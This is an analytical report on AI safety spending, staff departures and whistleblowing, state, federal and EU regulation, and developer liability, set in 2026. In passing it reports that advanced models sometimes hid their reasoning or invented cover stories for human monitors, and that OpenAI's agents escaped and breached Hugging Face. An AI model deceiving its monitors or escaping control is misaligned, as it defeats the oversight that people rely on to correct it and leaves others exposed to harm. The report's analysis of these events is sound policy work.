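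They were also short of time and money. NASA had promised to finish the core of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and its credibility with the White House and Congress depended on meeting the date. Managers received a screensaver that counted down to it. The shuttle program had lost about 40 percent of its budget's purchasing power in a decade, and its workforce, including contractors, had fallen from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002.

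While the space shuttle Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get pictures of its wing from the Defense Department. Managers ended the effort, and seemed more concerned with whether the requests had come through the proper channels than with the possible damage. The accident investigation board observed that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove it was safe. One engineer wrote an email calling the decision close to irresponsible but didn't send it up the chain of command.

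Safety staff attended the key meetings but didn't challenge the conclusions. The Board traced part of the problem to the reform after Challenger, which created a headquarters office with no direct authority over safety staff elsewhere in NASA. Those staff still depended for funding on the programs and centers they were supposed to check. The Board recommended a technical authority funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule.

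Investigators who know that a disaster happened will find faults that luckier organisations share. NASA also had no commercial rival, so the case is weak evidence about competition and better evidence about how reforms decay. Budget cuts and a long run of safe landings were enough to reduce the safety office's influence, without anyone abolishing it. An AI company's safety team would be vulnerable in the same way if the head of a product launch controlled the team's computing power.

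### Whether measured culture predicts accidents

Researchers usually measure safety culture by asking staff questions such as whether managers put safety ahead of deadlines. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) combined many such studies and found a correlation of about −0.24 between an organisation's score and its later injuries. If half of all workplaces had poor scores and half had high injury rates, a correlation of that size would mean that about 62 percent of workplaces with poor scores had high injury rates, compared with 38 percent of those with good scores.

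The link between past injuries and later safety culture scores, at about −0.29, was slightly stronger than the link between scores and later injuries. A good score may therefore partly reflect a recent run without accidents, which is also when complacency sets in. Scores predicted injuries less well over longer periods. The most reliable predictor of injuries was whether staff believed management was committed to safety.

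Most of this research concerns ordinary injuries, which can be a poor guide to catastrophes. BP's refinery in Texas City had an improving injury record before an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. A review panel later found that BP had wrongly taken injury figures as a sign that its plants were under control. A survey of the refinery's staff gave a clearly better warning. Consultants reported in January 2005 that workers had an exceptional fear of being killed on the job. This case was chosen because it ended badly, so it can't show how often surveys give such warnings.

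No frontier developer appears to have published a safety culture survey that outsiders could compare with another company's. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists anonymous staff surveys as one way to check that people feel able to raise concerns, so companies that signed it have a reason to run them. For now, the public evidence is mostly resignations, letters and leaks from people who feel strongly, and a company where nobody complains may just have staff who are more afraid to speak up.

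### How staff can hold spending up

Staff can leave, speak out or refuse to do the work. All three have some force in AI because few people can train or evaluate the most advanced models, and a researcher who resigns can take that expertise to a rival within weeks. A threat to leave can protect a safety budget even if nobody resigns. Outsiders would rarely hear about those cases, so public resignations probably understate the influence of staff.

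In an older example, from 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons. But the contract was small for a company of Google's size. In 2024 Google dismissed about 50 people after protests over a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and in 2025 it dropped the weapons pledge.

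Employees' shares are one reason this kind of pressure weakens. An employee with $5 million in company stock loses $250,000 if a safety delay lowers the share price by 5 percent. The same employee would lose far more if an accident ruined the company, but that loss is less certain and further away. Now that Anthropic is listed, its employees can see every day how bad news affects the share price. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the shares first fell below their offer price in premarket trading on 24 November, the day Axios reported alarm among the staff. The timing doesn't show that the report caused the fall.

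Selling shares can also make employees rich enough to resign over a matter of principle. Most of Anthropic's employees will be able to sell the rest of their vested stock by mid-May 2027.

Resignations can also leave a company with fewer people willing to object. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that those who care most about an organisation's decline are often the first to leave, taking their complaints with them. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 safety staff would oppose a rushed launch. If 30 percent of them and 10 percent of the others leave each year, and the company replaces nobody, after two years about 20 of the remaining 68 would oppose the launch, a fall from 40 to 29 percent even though nobody has changed their mind.

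Growth has a similar effect. If 200 of a company's first 500 employees joined because of safety, but only a tenth of the next 4,500 do, the number of such employees rises to 650 while their share falls from 40 to 13 percent. The larger group might do more safety research but would find it harder to win an argument about a launch.

### Departures from OpenAI

OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024. Jan Leike resigned in May, writing that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. According to Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who also left, OpenAI had about 30 people working on AGI safety, and roughly half had left by August. In October, Miles Brundage left and the company disbanded the AGI Readiness team he led, which had advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI.

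These departures don't seem to have raised OpenAI's spending on safety, but they moved some of its safety expertise to Anthropic, a competitor. That may have helped Anthropic's safety work, but it left fewer people at OpenAI to object to later decisions.

Staff had more success with a demand that the company could easily meet. OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in vested equity by refusing to sign. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, objecting to broad confidentiality agreements. Most of the dangers that worried them weren't illegal,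 so ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help.

### The letter and dismissals of 2026

In July 2026, about a week after OpenAI disclosed its role in the breach of Hugging Face, senior employees of the biggest AI companies jointly asked the US government to slow development so that safety and security could catch up. They made the request in an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, as ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports. Their request is harder to dismiss as self-serving than one from a chief executive. They also asked for a common rule for rival companies, the kind of rule that does best in Gan's model.

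In September, an Anthropic engineer resigned and called for a pause, according to AP. Amodei's essay that month made the letter's argument under nearly the same title. Staff may have influenced him, but he had also just seen his company's models break into other organisations.

Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he says the company told him he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

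Balesni had been working with other companies to preserve that ability. He says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety groups, and he denies leaking its intellectual property. In their letter, the researchers say he removed sensitive details before sharing material, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI's research leaders rejected this account. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, they said an investigation had found clear violations of the rules on sensitive information and a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They denied ever firing anyone for raising concerns, and agreed with the researchers that the whole industry should commit to keeping models monitorable.

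Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared. A company needs to protect its secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule. But if OpenAI gave the three no specific explanation, their colleagues can't tell which conversations with evaluators are safe, and some may now say less than the rules allow. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from METR. The company's agreements with four outside assessors in November show that it didn't abandon outside assessment altogether, but it's unclear how freely its employees will talk to them.

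The same question had already arisen in January 2026, when OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her dismissal. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* that twenty House Democrats had asked Altman to protect whistleblowers.

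### The warnings of November 2026

By late November, the concern had spread to unreleased models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or invented a cover story for human monitors.

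Several employees said that executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were, and staff who knew the models feared that managers would choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and mentioned a delay to pre-training. So Anthropic had decided on at least some delay before the article appeared, although staff may have pressed for it earlier.

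The report's two dozen sources are too many to dismiss as a few disgruntled individuals, so it is good evidence of a serious disagreement. But they are a tiny, self-selected fraction of the people who work on AI, which makes the report weak evidence of what most employees think. Because the sources are anonymous, readers also can't tell how many work on the models in question or how many belong to each company.

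Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies, much as Musk suggested in September. Companies would give up revenue, but as Anthropic's spokesperson pointed out, keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. A company could also appear restrained while using its internal models to help train more capable ones.

Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that a former OpenAI safety employee calls the company's safety culture inherently broken and wants the industry to bring in experts from aviation and nuclear engineering. Such experts could help a company set up better reporting lines, but expertise alone may not be enough, since NASA had excellent engineers and still had serious safety failures.

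### What the law protects

Legal protection makes speaking out less risky, but the existing laws leave large gaps. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some safety staff. The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. Congress had not passed the bill described in the table's third column by the beginning of December.

| | California's SB 53 | EU rules | Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) |
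|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers, including contractors and former employees | Current and former employees, and independent contractors |
| What they can report | Specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 itself | Breaches of the AI Act | Substantial and specific dangers, security weaknesses and breaches of federal law on AI |
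| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, their managers or internal investigators | The company or public authorities, and the public in limited circumstances | The federal government, including Congress, or people with authority inside the company |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Someone who had foreseen the breach of Hugging Face would have struggled to show that it met this definition. A capability researcher who noticed a danger might not qualify for the law's whistleblower protections, because assessing risk isn't part of their job.

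The law does make retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must provide clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and tell their directors about the reports every quarter. These rules might have helped Korbak if his internal warnings met the law's standard of danger. But SB 53 doesn't list private evaluators, such as METR, among the people whom staff can safely tell. This is a serious omission because embedded evaluators depend on candid employees.

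The EU rules cover more people but apply only to breaches of the law, and many dangerous decisions are legal. It is also unclear how much the rules would help someone fired by a US company in San Francisco.

The federal bill would protect workers who report dangerous conduct even if it is legal, and they would need only a reasonable belief that the danger was real. It would also override clauses that force disputes into private arbitration. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office, argues that restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements discourage staff from going to the government. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for financial fraud. Without one, a researcher could still lose a great deal by speaking out, because protection from dismissal doesn't compensate for a fall in the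 value of their shares.

U.S. senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that Chuck Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The act was still pending on 5 November. In June, Grassley and Chris Coons had also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defense bill, but the Senate voted in July against starting debate on that bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

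*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that negotiations over the defense bill were continuing on 1 December. If the whistleblower text doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to start again with Democrats controlling both chambers. Even if it passes in its current form, it would not protect the employees who took their concerns to Axios, because it covers reports to the government and within the company but not to the press.

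## What the law requires of developers

The employees who called for a slowdown in July 2026 wanted the government to impose it, and by late November their employers did too. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict limits on the same day.

Laws can bind companies that would never make voluntary safety commitments. But most of the laws that now apply to frontier developers let each company decide how demanding its safety plan will be, and fines in the United States are tiny.

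### How a rule changes the sum

A developer that alone spends four weeks testing a model before release loses four weeks to every rival. A law that requires the same tests of all developers removes this disadvantage because it delays them all equally.

This works only if the rivals obey. A purely self-interested company obeys when

chance of a fine × size of the fine + expected loss of market access > saving from breaking the rule

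The EU's AI Act lets regulators fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion of revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion. If the company sees a one-in-five chance of the full fine, the expected penalty is $300 million. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and New York's RAISE Act caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

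| Law | Largest fine per violation, at $50 billion of revenue | Expected fine at a one-in-five chance | Time it takes to earn the largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | $1.5 billion | $300 million | 11 days |
| RAISE Act, repeat violation | $3 million | $600,000 | 32 minutes |
| SB 53, or a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | $200,000 | 11 minutes |

California would have to prove 1,500 separate violations for its fines to reach the EU's maximum. New York's legislature voted for fines of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million before signing the bill.

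Even the EU's fine may be too small to deter a company. The company in the earlier example stood to earn $500 million by releasing a model a month early, more than the expected penalty of $300 million. Regulators also tend to fine companies well below the maximum. Ireland's privacy regulator fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, about 1.1 percent of Meta's revenue in the previous year, under a law that allows 4 percent. If the Commission imposed the same share of its maximum, the expected fine would be about $80 million.

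Losing access to a market can cost more than a fine. If the company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU, a three-month ban there would cost it $2.5 billion. A one-in-ten chance of a ban adds $250 million to the expected fine of $300 million, which makes the expected cost of early release slightly higher than the expected gain.

A law can also reduce the temptation to cheat, because rivals that have to complete the same tests are less likely to put pressure on a company to release early. In the same example, a rival's progress tripled the gain from early release to $1.5 billion. A modest penalty may therefore be enough while companies expect each other to comply, but a much larger one may fail if they stop expecting it.

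### Disclosure, frameworks, audits and blocking

Lawmakers have used four approaches. They can require developers to disclose information, follow their own safety frameworks, or undergo an outside audit, or they can let officials block a model.

| Law | When it applies | Designs it uses |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Disclosure and blocking, with frameworks and outside evaluation through a voluntary code |
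| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Disclosure and an enforceable framework |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Disclosure and an enforceable framework |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Passed in 2026 | Disclosure and a yearly outside audit |

Disclosure rules cost companies the least. Under the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These steps don't make a model safer in themselves, but they give customers, researchers and officials information they can act on.

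The Act places extra duties on developers whose models pose a systemic risk, which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. These developers must evaluate their models, test them by attacking them, secure them and report serious incidents, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. A Code of Practice from July 2025 offers one way to meet these duties. Signatories write a safety framework, send the EU AI Office a report on each model before its release, and normally bring in outside evaluators. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, but both must still obey the Act.

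California was the first US state to make companies' own safety frameworks enforceable. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and places its heaviest duties on those with revenue above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York's law is similar but allows only 72 hours for most reports.

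Under SB 53, California's attorney general can act when a company breaks its own framework. No outsider had that authority when OpenAI failed to deliver the computing power it had promised to its Superalignment team. A company can still rewrite its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unconditional promise would have been legal under that rule.

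Anthropic also wrote a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, as thezvi points out. This lets a company put its more ambitious promises in a document that the state doesn't enforce. A company has a decent reason to do this, since it might promise less if it faced a fine for every lapse. But the legal minimum then depends on the more cautious document.

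Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit, which makes companies less likely to exaggerate their precautions when they report on themselves. But an auditor who checks only whether a company followed its own plan would still pass a company whose plan promised very little.

The European Commission can overrule a developer. It can require the developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. These powers clearly matter to a company with European customers, but they are less effective against dangerous training or internal use in California, where OpenAI's agents escaped.

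The US government has restricted AI models without any law designed for the purpose. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, according to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026). The White House also reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit its next release. Both restrictions ended within weeks after informal negotiations. Officials can act quickly this way, but a company can't plan its safety budget around a power that has no written criteria for its use. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who argue that such "presidential regulation" is less stable and less accountable than a statute.

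### A minimum for safety spending

None of these laws sets a minimum for safety spending. The EU's Code of Practice comes closest, committing signatories to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk appropriate staff, money and computing power, but it doesn't specify amounts.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. A third of Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's R&D compute spending in 2025 would be about $1.4 billion.

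If the law fixed the share of spending that goes to safety research, a manager couldn't cut it to pay for a product launch. But every company would have a reason to relabel other work as safety research, and regulators have no common definition or audited accounts to check the labels against. The figure of one third is a judgment about priorities, since nobody has calculated how much spending would be enough. By Gan's formula, raising the share from 5 percent to a third would help labs learn about safety roughly 1.8 times as fast, but racing labs would use part of that gain to speed up development.

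A law can instead require a result, such as showing that a model won't help a novice make a biological weapon, and let the company spend whatever that takes. This avoids arguments about accounting. But it protects safety research only as far as it helps a company meet the requirement, so companies could still easily cut work on dangers that no test covers yet.

### Enforcement so far

The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began. It can request documents and information, and can fine a company that refuses or gives misleading answers. It can also conduct its own evaluations of models. No fine under these powers appears to have become public by early December, but this is weak evidence of inactivity, because the Commission can request information without announcing it and four months is a short time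 for a complex case.

The breach of Hugging Face happened about three weeks before the new powers took effect. It would have been a difficult first case anyway, because it is unclear how far the Act applies to a model that a developer uses internally and hasn't yet put on the European market.

In an early test of SB 53 in February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Fortune. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable at hacking, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI replied that its framework required these only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Ambiguity in rules that a company writes for itself tends to favor the company. A prosecutor may also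 hesitate to spend years on a case worth $1 million.

Companies have also gone to court. Transformer reported in July that SpaceXAI was challenging a California law with arguments that could threaten AI transparency laws in general. If courts accept those arguments, transparency laws, the lightest of the four designs, may be the most legally vulnerable.

### Postponement and pre-emption

Lawmakers can postpone a law, just as a company can rewrite a promise, but they have to do it in public. The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending law took effect and postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also gave AI built into regulated products another year, until August 2028. The Commission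 had argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that simpler rules would help European companies compete.

A company that had prepared on time therefore paid for compliance that its rivals could put off for 16 months. Before the next deadline, it may wait to see whether that one is postponed too. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter more for the dangers of frontier AI, were not postponed.

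In the United States, the main threat to state AI laws is pre-emption, where federal law overrides state law. Congress has so far refused to pre-empt them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025, President Trump signed an order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also cut states with "onerous" laws off from part of a federal broadband fund.

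An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has made this argument against each of the administration's attempts to override state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But federal pressure can lead a state to change its law without a court ruling. After xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, the state replaced it in May 2026 with a version that mostly requires companies to notify people. EPIC said the change removed many important safety and testing requirements.

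Utah Republican Doug Fiefia proposed a bill that would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The bill passed a state House committee without opposition, but it died in the Senate after the White House told the majority leader there that it was "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) also reports that Fiefia later unseated a state senator. He plans to bring the proposal back.

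The technology industry's case for a single national standard deserves some weight. States introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, argues that conflicting rules are particularly expensive for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The CCIA also estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government $600 billion by 2035, but that estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI.

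However, most of those state bills have little to do with catastrophic risk, and the frontier laws of California and New York are similar enough that one company can comply with both. Any frontier developer that wants customers in California already has to follow SB 53, so the strictest large state can set something close to a national rule. Replacing these laws with a weaker federal one would make the rules more uniform but lower the minimum standard developers must meet.

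Competition between countries gives lawmakers another reason to hesitate. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Trump has used the danger of China catching up as an argument for lighter rules. A legislature that accepts this argument will feel much the same pressure as a company whose rival has just released a better model. The pressure grows as the gap narrows, which may be when safeguards matter most.

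Some rules apply to any company that sells in a market, wherever it is based. The EU's AI Act binds a Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe just as it binds OpenAI. This protects companies from losing European customers to a less careful foreign rival, but it doesn't slow that rival's research at home.

### The Frontier Act

A federal law could bind every US developer. The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the Frontier Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced with others on 23 July 2026. Like SB 53, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Its requirements increase with the size of the developer, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

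According to Transformer, the bill would require all covered developers to publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Larger ones would also have to follow a published framework, pass an independent compliance audit every year, and assess the catastrophic risks of their internal models every quarter. The very largest would need an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model's development, internal use or release if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so the bill combines all four designs.

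A model that might help automate AI research in dangerous ways next year could fail to meet the "imminent" standard, even if the developer's safeguards were already inadequate. The bill would also stop every other federal official, including the president, from suspending models in this way. That would make the rules more predictable, but it would leave the decision with one member of the president's cabinet.

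The hardest argument has been over whether federal law should override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a June draft would have done so for three years. More than 200 state lawmakers objected, and Fiefia said at a debate in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The version introduced in July was narrower. It would block new state obligations for developers only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but these are still the main contents of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Several analysts noticed that the state rules would end before the federal ones began.

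On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would let states keep laws that protect people more than the federal law does, although someone would have to decide which laws those are. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models, according to Lau and colleagues. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

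If the bill doesn't pass before January, she will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that her party controls. The Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass a bill in the House, but they would need four Republican senators to end a filibuster. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so the Democrats would be about 31 votes short in the House and 11 short in the Senate. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan is more hopeful that Republicans will cooperate, because they have seen the results of doing nothing.

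### What Amodei wants Congress to pass

Anthropic has called for stricter rules as the danger has become easier to see. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained that the company had at first supported only transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, because he worried that rules written too early would create pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. He now wanted AI developers to be regulated somewhat like the aviation industry. Models would undergo compulsory tests for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block the release of any that failed.

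His November proposals go further. Developers would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, rather than only before release. Government agencies, or private organisations licensed by them, would test the models, and officials could block training and internal use as well as sales. Companies would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. All frontier companies would also have to accept embedded evaluators.

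Amodei would rather have an agency block models that lack safeguards than cap computing power. The agency would decide which safeguards a model needs at each level of capability. The main difference from the Frontier Act's power of suspension is that the agency would not have to show that disaster was imminent. A compute cap would be easier to check, but it would restrict safe and dangerous models alike and would become less effective as developers learned to do more with each chip.

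He also wants a defined procedure for these decisions, to prevent arbitrary or secret ones. Anthropic has its own reasons to want such a procedure, because its models were suspended in June. But any developer is more likely to invest in passing a test if it knows what the test is and can appeal the result.

Foreign competition would make the law's waiting period harder to maintain. If each new US model had to wait two to three months and Chinese models never did, the delays would add up to six months after two or three generations. A six-month US lead would shrink by less than that, because researchers could keep using the previous model and Chinese companies would have less to copy. Amodei would rely on other measures to protect the lead: the export controls and protections against theft that he had already called for in September, and an end to China's remote access to data centres.

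Some critics think even this is too little. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Democratic Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Amodei considers stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

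### Whether the rules protect incumbents

Other critics think Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic too much. They accuse the company of seeking regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules or officials meant to restrain it. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) cites the US Civil Aeronautics Board, which approved no new major airline in 40 years.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, makes the economic version of the charge, arguing that Amodei's plan would impose fixed costs that large labs can absorb but the makers of small custom models can't, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He is right that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 4 percent for one with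 $500 million.

A threshold can spare smaller companies most of this. Amodei says that the rules Anthropic has supported apply "entirely or disproportionately to frontier companies". Whether that is true depends on where the threshold is set. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, claims that Anthropic circulated sample legislation with a threshold of 10^25 calculations, about 1 percent of what today's frontier models use. California, New York and the Frontier Act use 10^26. If HotAir is right about the draft, Sacks' objection is strong against that threshold, but much weaker against a law like SB 53, which also exempts companies with modest revenue from the most expensive duties.

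Small models can still be dangerous, particularly if anyone can download them and remove their safeguards. Lawmakers must therefore either miss some risks or burden companies that pose very little risk. A threshold based on tested capabilities would match the danger better than one based on computing power, but every developer near the threshold would have to pay for the tests.

The timing also makes critics suspicious. Chinese open-weight models are undercutting US companies on price, and Tom's Hardware cites a Mozilla estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by just over four months. Kristy Loke of King's College London thinks the US companies have both safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute accepts that many of their safety concerns are sincere, but warns against letting the companies form a "safety cartel". In *Who Should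 Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when it asked for a slower pace.

A rule may help Anthropic and still prevent a catastrophe, so a company's motives can't settle whether the rule is good. It makes more sense to look for terms that would help established companies without making anyone safer. One example is a cap on the number of licensed developers, which would shut out a careful newcomer. A safety test that any company can take wouldn't count as such a term, provided the agency publishes its criteria and the tests don't cost too much.

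It also matters who chooses the testers. Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry body modeled on the one that oversees US stockbrokers, and Altman, Musk and Nadella praised the idea. Such a body could hire people who understand frontier models, but the companies it supervised would probably influence it heavily. Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new government agency that also promotes competition, so that the officials who approve a model don't depend on the goodwill of a few large developers. Amodei would allow the testers to be either public officials or licensed private organisations.

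### Whether companies would just tick boxes

A law can also produce paperwork without making models safer. thezvi supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that anyone could write requirements that xAI or Meta couldn't game if they wanted to, and thinks Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could game them too. The major labs already test their models before release, so a duty to test may change little unless a bad result has consequences.

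Amodei's plan partly addresses this problem. Embedded evaluators could compare a developer's report with what its staff do, and the developer would have to persuade an agency that can refuse it permission to train its next model. The threat of refusal also gives managers a reason to fund safety research early, because a team that starts only after a failed test may delay the whole company. That reason disappears if the agency always grants permission. Companies would learn this within a few models and could cut their safety budgets to the minimum needed to complete the paperwork.

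## Liability, insurance and customers

When a model harms someone, the victim can sue its developer, and the prospect of paying damages gives the developer a reason to spend money on prevention. That reason would remain even if an agency approved every model and companies had little to fear from its tests. Insurers can add to the pressure by charging careless developers more, and customers can do so by taking their business elsewhere.

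### How a future lawsuit becomes a present cost

The standard account comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, models a company that can make accidents less likely by taking care. The best amount of care for society is the one that minimises

cost of care + probability of an accident × loss

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. If it could pay for the whole loss, it would choose the amount of care that is best for society.

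But a company can't pay more than it owns. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one. Lawyers call such a person or firm "judgment proof". Shavell also describes an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion could cause an accident with a loss of $1 trillion. It counts only a tenth of the loss when it decides how much to spend on safety. Suppose also that the yearly chance of the accident is 1 percent if the developer spends $1 billion a year on safety, and that each doubling of spending halves the chance.

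| What the developer counts | Yearly safety spending it would choose | Yearly chance of the accident |
|---|---|---|
| The whole $1 trillion | $3.2 billion | 0.32% |
| Only its own $100 billion | $1 billion | 1% |

The developer ignores nine tenths of the loss but cuts its safety spending by only about two thirds, because the first dollars reduce the risk the most. The accident is still about three times as likely as it should be.

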